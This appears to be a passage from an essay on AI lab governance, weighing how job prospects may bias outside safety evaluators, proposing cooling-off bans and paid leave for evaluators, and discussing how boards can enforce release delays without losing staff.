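An outside evaluator who owns no shares in a lab can have as strong a reason to be lenient as an insider who does, because many evaluators could earn far more at a lab. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year at a nonprofit and hopes to move to a job paying $1 million a year at the lab they are testing. If a harsh report would cut their chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points, it would cost them an average of $80,000 a year, or $320,000 over four years. That is slightly more than the $300,000 a delay would cost the employee in the earlier example.

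In banking, a senior federal examiner who has had continuing responsibility for a bank can't work for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. A similar rule for people who evaluate AI labs would delay the salary they could earn at a lab they had evaluated, but wouldn't take it away. The ban should also cover rival labs, because an evaluator who hoped to join a competitor might be too harsh on the lab being evaluated.

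A longer ban would work better but make hiring harder. Few people can evaluate the most capable models, and many of them wouldn't accept a job that kept them out of every frontier lab for three years. Evaluators could receive part of their old salary during the ban, as some traders do when they change banks. If 200 evaluators a year each received $200,000, this would cost $40 million a year, which is tiny compared with what the labs spend.

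A lab needs good safety staff, so it might also prefer to hire evaluators who had been right about its models, even if they had been harsh. Evaluators who believed this would have a reason to be accurate. A public record of their predictions and what later happened would make it easier for them to benefit from being right.

### When staff can leave the board behind

Directors without a stake can order a delay, but they need staff to carry it out. A board's power in practice therefore depends on how many researchers would stay, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023.

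Unvested equity discourages employees from objecting to their managers, but it may also discourage them from quitting en masse over a cautious board decision. A rival that wanted to hire all of Anthropic's staff would have to replace most of their roughly $85 billion in unvested stock units or persuade people to give them up. The equity would protect the board less if its decision caused the share price to collapse, because staff would then have less to lose by leaving.

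Boards can make a staff revolt less likely by explaining their decisions, which OpenAI's directors largely failed to do. If a board agreed in advance which test results would stop a release, and published those results when it stopped one, worried staff would have a decision they could defend. Many of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" might support the board.

A law that made every lab stop at the same test result would help even more. Today, a researcher who disliked a delay could move to a rival that wasn't delaying. Under such a law, moving would no longer let anyone resume work on a more dangerous model, so directors without a stake could enforce a delay without losing staff over it.
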